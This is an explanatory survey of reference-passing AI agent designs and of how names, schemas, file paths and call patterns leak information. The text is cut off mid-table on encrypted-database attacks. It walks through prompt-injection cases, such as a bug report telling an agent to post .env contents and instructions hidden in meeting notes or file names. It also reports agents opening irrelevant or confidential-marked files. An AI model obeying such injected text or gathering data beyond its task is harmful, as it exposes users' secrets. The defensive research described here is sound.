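# What names, schemas and file paths reveal when an AI agent never sees the data

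## What does a model see when it works on references?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries it out, such as by searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. Most agents feed whatever they fetch back to the model, so the model processes every email and table row. Fewer agents keep the contents in trusted storage and give the model a stand-in, such as a variable name or a random ID. The model can pass this stand-in from one step to the next without reading the value behind it. Researchers call the stand-in a variable, a handle or a reference, and an agent built around references has a reference-passing design.

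Metadata is everything visible about data other than the values: names, types, file paths, sizes, counts, times and patterns of use. An agent that never reads a medical record may still work with a column named `hiv_test_result`, and anyone who reads that name learns something about the people in the table.

### Agents, tools and injected text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop on which most agents run. The developer writes a system message with general instructions, and the user adds a task. The program sends both to the model, along with a description of every available tool. The model replies either in plain language or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the program allows the call, it runs it, adds the result to the conversation history and queries the model again.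 This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Each query contains the whole history as one string, so anything that enters the history reaches the model, and the company hosting it, again at every later turn.

A model learns what a tool does and which arguments it takes from the tool's description. *Code execution with MCP*, a November 2025 engineering article by Anthropic about the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems), includes a typical description. The tool `salesforce.updateRecord` updates a record in Salesforce, a customer database, and requires an object type (Lead, Contact, Account and so on), a record ID and the fields to change. The names, types and relations of these arguments make up the tool's schema. A database also has a schema, which consists of its tables and columns, their types and the links between them.

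Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content an agent will read, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public code repository. An attacker files a plausible report about a failed build and adds a paragraph, disguised as a system instruction, that tells the agent to read the file `.env` and post its contents as a public comment. The model receives the bug report and the instruction as one continuous text, and nothing in the syntax distinguishes them.

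Hiding contents helps here because the planner, the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, cannot follow instructions in text it never receives. Designers also hide contents to keep personal or commercial data from the model and its provider. Anthropic adds that hiding contents saves tokens. An agent may process 50,000 extra tokens if its model has to copy the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one tool to another.

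Security and privacy do not always require hiding the same things. A design built to stop injections would hide a stranger's bug report on a public site, even though the report isn't secret. The same design may leave a good deal of private data visible to the model, such as the amount of a bank transfer, which poses little danger because the bank's own system recorded it.

### From two models to a program

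In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two language models connected by ordinary software, which he called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and has access to tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison assumed that it might go rogue at any moment. The controller runs the tools and stores the results.

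Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email and assigns it to `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the message and stores it under that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller inserts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model. The controller stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2` and notifies the privileged model only that it is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing `$VAR2` without having seen the text of the email or the summary, and the controller replaces `$VAR2` with the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

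Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. This is a small case of declassification, the deliberate release of part of a protected value. He called the whole proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake can let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

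Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the pattern and built a system, CaMeL, to fix it. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model must, and an instruction planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Every step of the plan then runs as intended, but the document is sent to the attacker.

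CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which variables derive from which others. It tags each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before the program sends an email, the interpreter checks whether the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and can ask the user if it does not. But somebody must write and maintain the policies behind these checks, and users who face too many questions will approve everything.

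Willison also relayed a benefit he called a "privacy bonus". Extracting an address from a text is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model might be able to do it, perhaps on the user's own computer. The large planning model could stay in the cloud, and its provider would receive the user's query but never the tool outputs.

That bonus depends on where the quarantined model runs. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, as both the planner and the quarantined model in their main experiments, and Microsoft's sample configuration passes the untrusted text to gpt-4o-mini through a client for its Foundry service. In such a set-up, a hosted model still reads the text, even though the planner doesn't. The pattern also doesn't hide the user's request, which may reveal as much as anything in the mailbox.

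What the planner sees also depends on how often the system calls it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast CaMeL, whose planner writes the complete plan before anything runs, with FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, which calls its planner again for every action and redacts the tool outputs. A planner that works turn by turn can adapt to what happens, but it also receives a running record of the results, and the record's structure remains visible even after redaction.

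### The variable-passing planner

FIDES builds on a simpler mechanism that Costa and colleagues set out as an algorithm. Trusted code around the model does the following:

1. A tool returns a result, *v*.
2. The code creates a fresh name, *x*, which no other stored value bears.
3. It stores *v* in its own memory under *x* and appends *x*, not *v*, to the conversation history.
4. The model reads the history, picks the next tool and writes *x* where the argument belongs.
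5. Just before the call runs, the code looks up *x* and puts *v* in its place.

If a user wants the top three emails sent as a Slack message, the model first calls `read_emails(number=3)` and gets back the name `#read_emails_0`. It then calls `send_message` with that name as the message, and the recipient gets the emails themselves. The code can also restrict the model's output so that the model writes only names that exist.

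This works for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls and final answers solves it for every possible state of the stored data. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, but creating a calendar entry only if one of them asks for a meeting is not, because the right plan depends on what the emails say.

For tasks of the latter kind, FIDES can open a variable in two ways. The planner can inspect it in full, after which trusted code treats everything the planner does as influenced by that content. Or the planner can ask a quarantined model a question and fix the form of the answer in advance. A yes-or-no answer gives the planner one bit about the emails, namely whether they contain a meeting request. The planner can then have the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable and pass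 that variable to the calendar without reading it.

The full system also hides data selectively. Each piece of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality, and the code hides a value behind a variable only if its label is stricter than the label of what the planner already has. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid values based only on integrity and handled confidentiality by checking outgoing calls. So in the banking tasks, the planner could see the dates and amounts of transactions, but the subject lines were hidden behind variables because a stranger could have written them.

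The basic mechanism, a planner that only passed variables, blocked every injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. It did so even without policy checks, while 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, by the researchers' corrected count. But this protection made the agent less useful. With no attack under way, the planner completed between 38 and 57 percent of the tasks in the four environments, compared with 70 to 99 percent for the ordinary agent.

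In May 2026 Microsoft brought reference passing into a product by releasing FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the toolkit now replaces untrusted tool results with references of the form `var_<id>`, but only if a developer has labelled the source. It treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so that tool's results reach the model in full.

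Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that the agent does not directly copy secret data to places where an adversary can read them. The guarantee assumes that the user's messages and the agent's configuration, including system messages and tool descriptions, are "trusted and public". It therefore treats a table name in a tool description as something the attacker already knows, so revealing the name does not violate the guarantee.

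The proof does not cover implicit flows, which are leaks through what a program does rather than through data it copies. Someone who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer something about the data that led the agent to make them. The model also excludes timing and the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as impractical, because it would essentially bar the agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that may read secrets.

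### An invoice that the model never reads

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) starts from the harsher premise that the whole runtime, meaning the model and the agent software around it, may be hostile. It moves both the data and the power to act out of the runtime's reach. Its running example is an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to an approver.

When the agent asks for the invoice, a gateway (trusted code between the agent and its data) stores the document and returns a reference, written here as `INV_42` for readability. The actual reference is an unpredictable string, neither a hash of the invoice nor an encrypted copy, so nobody can work out the contents from it. The trusted store records who may use the reference, in which session, until when, for which version of the document and for which destinations.

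The reference comes with a short summary, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The runtime plans from this summary and proposes to send `INV_42` to `approver@corp.com`. The gateway adds the authenticated caller and session, writes the complete request in a fixed format and submits it to a policy engine, which approves only that exact request. A separate program, the executor, fetches the invoice and sends the email only after checking that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not been used before. If a hijacked runtime changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses. It can include a harmless hint with the refusal, such as saving a draft and asking for confirmation.

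The runtime never had the invoice itself, but the summary gave it the vendor, the amount and the due date, which for many purposes is equivalent. Ma and Schmid acknowledge this and call the summary an explicit declassification channel. They bound and measure its leakage separately from that of the references. Fixed rules produce the summary, without a language model. They keep up to eight fields or items from each container, cut text fields at 512 characters, and replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens. These rules do little to protect short texts. A message of two or three sentences fits well within 512 characters, so it can reach the runtime whole, apart from replaced identifiers and stripped suspicious markers.

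### What stays visible

Reference-passing designs differ in what they put behind a reference, but between them they leave the following in view.

| What remains visible | An example |
|---|---|
| Names of references | `#read_emails_0` records which tool produced the value |
| Tool names and descriptions | `salesforce.updateRecord` gives away the customer database in use |
| Schemas | A contact list keeps its column headings: email, phone, name |
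| File paths | The model itself writes the path when it asks for `.env` |
| Types | The placeholder `[PHONE_1]` marks a telephone number |
| Sizes | Ma and Schmid list size, beside type and expiry time, as metadata that a reference may carry |
| Counts | A list of 300 references stands for 300 items |
| Errors and refusals | A SecureClaw refusal contains a broad class of action and a reason code |
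| Order of calls | A calendar entry straight after a mailbox search suggests an invitation |

The contact list example comes from Anthropic and shows a version of the technique designed for privacy. An agent copies customers' details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. If the model's program prints the rows, trusted software first replaces each email address, telephone number and name with a placeholder such as `[EMAIL_1]`. The software restores the real values when the program passes them to the next tool. The model never receives a customer's name, but it does receive the column headings, the Salesforce record IDs and the number of customers, which comes from the last line of its own program.

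References themselves can reveal information. Costa and colleagues gave FIDES variables structured names to show the model where each value came from and what kind of thing it was. For example, `#read_channel_messages-result-0-3.body#` identifies the tool, the call, the position in the list and the field. In one of their recorded runs, the name also contains content. A tool returned hotel reviews indexed by hotel, and the variable became `#get_rating_reviews_for_hotels-result-0.Le Marais Boutique#`. This did no harm because the user had named the hotel in the request. But if a tool indexed its results by patient or client name, the same rule would put those names in the transcript. Numbered variables and random IDs avoid this problem but give the model less information about what it is handling.

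Counts alone can be enough to solve a task. In a recorded run of the simpler variable-passing planner, which cannot open its variables, the user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Channel names, message texts, senders and recipients were all hidden behind variables. The agent requested each channel's messages and got back lists of references, one of them empty. It added Alice to the channel with the empty list without learning its name. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion from the lengths of the lists.

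Costa and colleagues also noticed the planner guessing hidden content. One banking task asked for the price of a New Year's gift, and the transaction descriptions were hidden behind variables. Only one payment was dated 1 January, so the planner reported its amount. They count such successes as unreliable and would rather the planner had stopped to ask. But a plausible guess from a date is already a partial failure to keep the description confidential.

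Later versions may not remove this exposure, because the planner needs some structure in order to plan. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 description of the same line of work, anticipates labels fine enough to hide individual untrusted or confidential values "with the structure and the rest of the data revealed in the clear".

Visible names can carry attacks as well as information. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that searches and sorts the files on a computer, and assumes that the attacker controls file names as well as contents. If an agent hides the text of every document but lists the names unchanged, the attacker can still put instructions in the names.

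### Four observers

How much any of this matters depends on who is looking.

The model provider can read transcripts. It holds the system message, the tool descriptions, the user's request, and every reference and call in order, and it can compare one customer's sessions over months. It can learn from them without doing anything hostile. The FIDES threat model leaves this observer out because Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries do not directly see what passes between the agent and the model.

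A provider's transcript contains only what the agent happened to do, but an attacker who steers the agent can make it look for more. Ma and Schmid distinguish two degrees of control. With prompt injection, the attacker plants text and hopes that the model follows it. With a compromised runtime, the attacker controls the agent's software outright and can invent requests, replay old approvals, mix up sessions and guess at references. Either attacker can use the agent to get a file listing, another table's schema or the error that a wrong guess produces.

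Other people can only send queries and read the replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a user of a booking assistant who asks for a table for three, then asks in passing whether a friend called John has any bookings this week, supposedly to plan a surprise party. This user can't see the transcript or the list of tools, so he can learn about them only from the agent's answers.

The last observer is outside the conversation and sees its effects. Someone on the network can record the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets, and a website's owner can see which pages an agent requests and when. Costa and colleagues mention that a web search may show up in the analytics of the site it reaches. One person can hold two of these positions at once by planting an instruction on a page and then checking the server's log to see whether an agent obeyed it.

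## What can be inferred from names, schemas and file paths alone?

An agent that lists the files on a laptop may get back the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) uses this example to introduce a system that rewrites paths before they reach a model provider. The path alone reveals a good deal because people name files so that they can find them again without opening them.

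| Component | Likely reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| `/Users` | A personal computer | A folder copied from one |
| `alice` | The person who uses the computer | Its previous user |
| `acme` | Alice's employer | A client or a project |
| `legal` | The department handling the matter | Papers that Alice sent to a lawyer |
| `layoff` | Somebody is losing a job | A policy or a blank template |
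| `bob` | The person losing it | The document's author |
| `.pdf` | A finished document, ready to send or sign | A scan |

The components of a path also reveal more together than separately. A file with `layoff in its name could be a news article, but in a folder called `legal` it more likely concerns a real case. A first name alone identifies few people, but combined with an employer it can be enough to identify someone at a small company.

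Databases reveal similar information. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra et al., 2025) describes a doctor who wants a hosted language model to write a database query. The doctor asks how many patients the New York Hospital admitted "with HIV status as positive". The prompt contains this question and the schema of three tables. `Patients` has the columns `pid`, `name`, `hiv_status`, `diagnosis` and `treatment`. `Hospital` lists names and addresses, and `Admissions` links patients to hospitals by date. The model's provider can't run the query and never receives a row, but it learns that `Patients` has an `hiv_status` column and that "positive" is probably one of the column's values.

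The arrangement of the columns also shows which information can be linked to a named person. The `name` and `hiv_status` columns are in the same table, so anyone who obtained it would know whose test results they were reading. With the `Admissions` table as well, they could work out when each patient was in hospital, because it shares an ID column with `Patients`. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, counts the schema itself as sensitive because it shows what an organisation records about people.

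A list of tools can reveal what an organisation does. If an agent's tools include `check_embryo_storage`, `schedule_egg_retrieval` and `match_donor`, the organisation is almost certainly a fertility clinic, and most of the people whose records the agent handles are probably patients, partners or donors. The model receives these tool names even when the user only wants to move a meeting.

### Existence, person and value

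These examples mix three kinds of inference. An inference about existence concerns what kind of record someone keeps (the hospital records HIV status). An inference about a person links a record to someone (the PDF is about Bob). An inference about a value concerns what the record contains (Bob is losing his job).

A column name mainly lets an agent infer that a kind of data exists. A hospital database has an `hiv_status` column whether a given patient is positive or negative, so the name isn't evidence of that patient's status. A table called `hiv_positive_patients` is different, because having a row in it reveals the diagnosis. File names can support all three kinds of inference at once, since whoever named a file `layoff_bob` put part of its content in the name.

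Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a name should shift an observer's beliefs. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after seeing the name = odds before × (probability of the name if the claim is true ÷ probability of the name if the claim is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially gives Bob a 2 percent chance of being laid off this year, which is odds of 1 to 49. If Bob is being laid off, the chance that a file with this name appears in Alice's legal folder is 30 percent. If he isn't, the chance is still 0.3 percent, because he might have written a memo about layoffs or asked for a template. The file is 100 times as likely to appear if Bob is being laid off, so seeing it raises the odds to 100 to 49, or a probability of about 67 percent.

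Suppose that Bob runs the personnel department and his name appears on many such files. The chance of seeing the name if he is keeping his job might then be 10 percent. The ratio falls to 3, the odds become 3 to 49, and the probability that Bob is being laid off is only about 6 percent. An observer who doesn't know Bob's position could be badly wrong about the value. The inference about existence hardly changes, because in both cases someone at the company is probably dealing with layoffs.

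### How well field names mark sensitive data

SecureClaw's gateway has to decide which fields to protect before it can replace their values with references. Ma and Schmid audited how well a detector could make this decision without seeing the data. They used the 996 scenarios of AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in agent systems. The detector read each scenario's privacy instruction, application domain, record and field names, and declared types. It received no values or correct answers, and Ma and Schmid fixed its decisions before scoring them.

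The detector found 44,448 protected fields and missed 351, a recall of 99.22 percent. Its precision was 86.68 percent, which implies that it also flagged roughly 6,800 fields that needed no protection.

Ma and Schmid ran the audit to test a defence, but the result also shows how well an attacker could locate sensitive data from names. A hijacked agent could compile a similar list from the names and types it can see and use it to decide which references to pursue. The attacker would also need less accuracy than the gateway, because it could miss some sensitive fields and still find the rest. In 117 of the 996 scenarios, the detector missed at least one sensitive field, which would have let a secret reach the model unprotected.

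An attacker would probably do somewhat worse than the detector. The detector was helped by a privacy instruction that stated what to protect in each task, which an attacker may not have. Ma and Schmid also describe the scenarios as their development inventory, so performance on unfamiliar schemas could be lower. The detector only identified which fields were sensitive, without guessing their contents.

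File names can mark sensitive data just as clearly, because anyone who sees the listing can use a warning in a file name to identify which file is worth opening. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents collect more personal data than their tasks require, with no attacker involved. Two of the seven behaviours it tested for were opening an irrelevant file whose name contained sensitive keywords and opening a file marked `[CONFIDENTIAL: DO NOT READ]`. Across 1,182 cases, ten agents acquired data beyond the task 7 to 52 percent of the time. These rates combine all seven behaviours, so they don't measure how much more likely an agent is to open a file because of a revealing name.

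### Classifiers that read only the path

Researchers have been predicting what files contain from their names and locations since well before language-model agents existed, often because they couldn't lawfully or practically open the files. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020), in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, trained classifiers on 1,010,000 real file paths from 55,312 storage systems. Project VIC, a non-profit that helps investigators, had collected the paths, about 29 percent of which led to abusive or exploitative material.

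The researchers put all the paths from each storage system in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier couldn't score well simply by recognising a drive it had already seen. Their best model, a neural network that read up to the last 300 characters of each path, classified 97 percent of the paths correctly and found 94 percent of those that led to illegal or exploitative files. But this is an unusually favourable case, since earlier research had found that offenders tend to name such files with a specific vocabulary. Ordinary office files may not have such distinctive names.

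Folder names can indicate what a file contains when its own name doesn't. *Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material* (2020) addresses images with names such as `IMG_01.png`. One of its methods classifies each folder name in the path separately, as if it were a file name, so a single suspicious folder name can flag hundreds of neutrally named images.

Other studies found useful information in more ordinary names. *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?* (Nguyen, Raff and Sant-Miller, 2019) showed that a network reading only file names could help predict which files contained malware. *Document Type Classification using File Names* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2024) describes a classifier that sorts documents by type and can set aside names that are too ambiguous. It labelled the rest with 96.7 percent accuracy, and these included more than 80 percent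 of the documents that belonged to one of its categories. It was also about 442 times faster than DiT, a more complex document classifier. At that speed, an observer could sort all of a very large file listing and examine only the interesting part.

### What language models predict from column names

The path classifiers needed labelled examples, but a language model can interpret many names without any. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) asked models which columns of a table would best predict an outcome. In one version, they gave GPT-4 a single column name and the outcome, such as "blood pressure" and "heart failure", but no data, and it returned an importance score between 0 and 1. An ordinary statistical model trained on the highest-scoring columns performed about as well as one trained on columns chosen by LASSO, a standard method that examines the data.

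This ability matters for privacy because one column can predict the hidden values in another. If a gateway hides `hiv_status` but shows `treatment`, a patient's treatment may reveal their HIV status. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that a model could identify such columns from the schema alone.

A later study, *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026), found a less consistent benefit. It gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, summary statistics for each column, with either the real name, an anonymous label or another column's name. On tasks that required predicting a number, real names improved the average R² by 0.196 over anonymous labels, but this average comes from only three datasets. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) On classification tasks, the gain was just 0.016 on a scale where 0.5 is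 chance and 1 is perfect. Statistical methods generally chose better columns than the small model, although the larger Llama-3.3-70B came closer to them.

Picking out a useful column is easier than guessing the number in it. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task on 20 scientific datasets with five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model had to predict one number in a row from the other numbers in that row. With no example rows and no column names, the median R² was −13.4. Adding the names raised it to −0.335, which is still worse than guessing the average every time.

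The names became much more useful once the models also had a few complete rows. With five example rows, the correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 over the same rows without names. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse. With 100 example rows, the correct names added only 0.04, because the models could learn most of the pattern from the numbers.

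Ma and colleagues interpret the names as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that data can correct. To test this, they built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs always had the same value in the examples, so only the names distinguished them. Swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. As they added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. Six of the 20 datasets came out after all five models' training cutoffs, and the models did comparably well on those, so memorisation alone can't explain the results.

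In a reference-passing design, the risk of revealing column names therefore depends on what else the model can see. A model that knows the names but sees no values can make only a poor guess at a number, but if an error message or summary reveals a few complete rows, the names can help it estimate a missing value in other rows whose remaining fields are visible.

Public data are an exception, because a model may already know the values. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) introduced several tests for this, including a header test in which the model receives the column headings and first few rows of a table and has to continue the rows exactly as they appear in the original file. A longer paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), applied the tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 tables. Both models had memorised the opening rows of every one of these tables that was on the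 public internet before 2021, and essentially all of the well-known Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris tables. The tests showed no memorisation of new datasets. Hiding the values of a famous public table may therefore achieve little if the model can recognise the table, but these results don't suggest that a model can recall a hospital's private records from their headings.

### Why a model reads more than a keyword filter

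A keyword filter looks for words on a list. It would catch `password` or `salary`, but it could easily miss `comp_review`, `Gehalt` (German for salary) or `talk_with_bob_before_friday`. It also can't distinguish between meanings of the same word. In a programmer's folder, `pip` is a tool for installing Python software, but in `hr/pip_bob.docx` it's probably a performance improvement plan, often a step towards dismissal. A language model can use the folder name to tell which is meant, because its training data includes both uses.

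Xia and Park measured the difference on 30 file names held back for testing. Their rules flagged no harmless names but found only 40 percent of the sensitive ones. When they added a small language model that can run on an ordinary processor, the system found all the sensitive names, though the reported scores imply that about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. Thirty names are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large, and the model was much weaker than those that agents normally use.

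Neighbouring names help in tables too. In *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025) used GPT-4o to identify columns that contain personal data. They gave it each column's name and values, with the names of the other columns and a description of the dataset as context. The context appeared to improve detection on public datasets from Kaggle and OpenML. A column called `date` may be harmless in a table of weather readings, but beside `patient_id` and `ward` it probably records when somebody was in hospital.

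Names that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. Suppose a file listing contains `berlin_lease_end.pdf`, `relocation_faq_draft.docx` and `works_council_notice.docx`. (A works council represents employees in German companies.) Together, these names suggest that a company is about to close its Berlin office. Suppose, again for illustration, that each name is five times as likely to appear when a closure is planned. If the names are independent pieces of evidence, all three together are 125 times as likely, which raises an initial 1 percent probability of a closure to about 56 percent.

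The calculation fails if one innocent explanation accounts for all three names. A move to a bigger office across town would also involve an expiring lease, questions from staff and a notice to the works council. The three names are then closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and multiplying the ratios greatly overstates the chance of a closure.

A filter that checks each name separately will miss such combinations. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) tries to account for them in tables by using a language model to rate each column on three levels. The middle level is for data that could identify a person when combined with other attributes, such as demographics. To rate a column, the model receives all the table's headings and a few sample rows.

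### When names mislead

A name records what somebody intended when they created a file or column, but the plan or the contents may have changed since. The company might decide to keep Bob but leave `layoff_bob.pdf` where it is. A column called `fax_number` might now hold mobile numbers but keep its old name because renaming it would break other software.

Names can also be wrong from the start. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) includes a test with deliberately misleading column names. Columns with names such as `credit_card_number` and `ssn` (for a US social security number) contained only ordinary integers or free text, while columns with harmless-sounding names contained personal data. A system that examined the values got all seven test cases right, but someone who saw only the names could not have noticed the deception.

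Many names are uninformative. *What's in a Name?* (2023) examined names users gave to computer-aided design files. In a random sample of 250, only 20.8 percent clearly described the object, as "Coffee Mug" does. Another 44.4 percent were ambiguous, such as "Assem Test" and "Sample Document 2". A name that reveals nothing about the object may still reveal something about a person, as in the paper's example "Mark's First Document".

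Software also generates names that don't depend on the contents. *Learning from Context* (2019) added file paths to a malware detector that already examined the files' contents. The paths improved detection overall, but they made almost no difference for one group of files in the Downloads folder, because the harmless and malicious files in that group had similar default paths.

Even an informative name can lead to mostly false alarms when the thing it suggests is rare. In tests, Pereira and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged between 0.5 and 1 percent of harmless files from other sources. Suppose a storage service holds a million files, 100 of them illegal. With 94 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag 94 illegal files and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. In a collection like the training data, where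 29 percent of the paths led to illegal files, the same error rates would make about 97 percent of the flags correct.

When sensitive files are common, an observer can often guess correctly that a file is sensitive without reading its name. *StackInsights* (2017) describes a system that predicts from metadata which of a company's files are sensitive. To train it, the researchers scanned the contents of 114,854 files from one data centre and 39,571 from another. They found sensitive information in 57.65 percent of the first set and 53.79 percent of the second, so someone who called every file sensitive would have been right more than half the time.

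## What do telephone records and encrypted databases teach?

Research on reference-passing agents is only a few years old, but two older kinds of system also hide contents and leave metadata visible. Telephone companies record who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Encrypted databases let a server search data it cannot decrypt. Researchers have measured what an observer can learn from the metadata in each.

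### Telephone calls without their contents

In 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Officials replied that the records were only metadata. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell, computer scientists at Stanford University, tested how sensitive such records are and published their main results in 2016.

Volunteers installed MetaPhone, an Android app that sent their phone logs to the researchers. Sophos' *Basic phone logs can reveal intimate details, study finds* (2016) reports that there were 823 volunteers, and that each needed a Facebook account so that the researchers could confirm their age and check some of the results. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* reports that the logs covered more than 250,000 calls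 and 1.2 million texts. For each one, the logs gave the other party's number, the time and the length.

In *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014), an interim report on 546 participants, the researchers searched two public directories, Yelp and Google Places, for all 33,688 numbers the participants had been in contact with, and identified 18 percent of them. They then marked the organisations in sensitive lines of business. Over the few months of records, 57 percent of participants had at least one call with a health service, 10 percent with a legal service, 8 percent with a mental health or family service and 7 percent with a gun seller or repairer.

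A call to a health service reveals little, because more than half the participants made or received one, but a call to a specialised number reveals much more. One participant was in contact with several neurology practices, a specialist pharmacy and a hotline for a drug used only to treat relapsing multiple sclerosis. Another spoke at length with cardiologists and made short calls to a reporting line for a heart monitor. A third had a long early-morning call with her sister, rang a Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks.

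The researchers used public sources to confirm the heart condition and another participant's ownership of a rifle. They didn't ask the other participants in their examples because the matters were too sensitive, so those inferences remain plausible guesses. They could check their guesses about religion more systematically. They assumed that people belong to the religion whose organisations they call most, and were right about 11 of 15 participants. With so few people, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 45 to 92 percent. The 2016 paper describes its data as "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016).

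A telephone number is an unusually revealing reference because it stays the same for years and anyone can look up many numbers in a public directory. There is no such directory for the random IDs in an agent's transcript.

### What a searchable database gives away

Suppose a company keeps its encrypted email on somebody else's server and wants to search it for the word "merger". With searchable symmetric encryption, the company's software uses a secret key to turn the word into a token. The server looks up the token in an encrypted index and returns the matching emails, without learning the word or being able to read the emails.

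The server still learns which stored emails match each token (the access pattern). In most designs the same word produces the same token, so the server also learns when two searches are for the same word (the search pattern). Hiding everything is possible, but *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) notes that the work for each search would then grow in proportion to the whole collection. Designers of practical systems accept some leakage instead.

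Early definitions of security did not make this leakage explicit, as Brown University's *How to Search on Encrypted Data* recounts. Curtmola, Garay and colleagues (2006), in *Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, proposed stronger definitions, and later researchers credit them with the leakage function, a designer's explicit list of what a protected system still reveals. For a collection of documents *D* and a series of searches *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, a typical one is:

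L(*D*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = (document sizes, which searches repeat, which documents match each search)

To prove a system secure, its designers write a simulator, a program that receives only the output of L. They show that the simulator can produce a fake record of everything the server sees, and that no feasible test can distinguish it from a real one. The server therefore learns nothing beyond that output. Ma and Schmid wrote a function like L for SecureClaw. A proof of this kind doesn't show how much someone could infer from the output using outside knowledge, and researchers began attacking encrypted databases to find out.

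### Counting repeated values

Deterministic encryption always turns the same value into the same ciphertext. This lets a server find every row with a given diagnosis without decrypting any, but also count how often each ciphertext occurs.

Suppose a clinic replaces the diagnosis in each of 1,000 records with a token, always using the same token for the same diagnosis. An attacker knows from public statistics how common five conditions are among similar patients. The attacker matches the most frequent token with the most common condition, the second most frequent with the second most common, and so on.

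| Token | Records | Attacker's guess | Public rate | True diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `t81` | 420 | High blood pressure | 41% | High blood pressure |
| `t07` | 230 | Diabetes | 22% | Asthma |
| `t55` | 210 | Asthma | 21% | Diabetes |
| `t32` | 110 | Depression | 12% | Depression |
| `t19` | 30 | HIV | 4% | HIV |

The attacker gets 560 records right and confuses diabetes with asthma in the other 440. If the clinic's patients were a random sample of the population behind the statistics, chance would reverse the frequency order of those two conditions about three times in ten. It would almost never reverse the order of depression and HIV, because their rates are much further apart. The attacker can calculate these odds too, and so can be fairly confident about the 30 HIV records while doubting much of the rest of the column.

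Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tried this on the 2009 records of 200 large US hospitals, each with between about 13,000 and 122,000 patients. They simulated databases built like CryptDB, a 2011 system that removes layers of encryption from a column until the server can run the queries an application needs. Columns that must support equality searches end up under deterministic encryption. The simulated attacker had the encrypted columns but saw no queries, and used 2004 records from a largely different set of hospitals as a guide.

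| Column | Possible values | Recovered from deterministic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 2 | All patients at every hospital |
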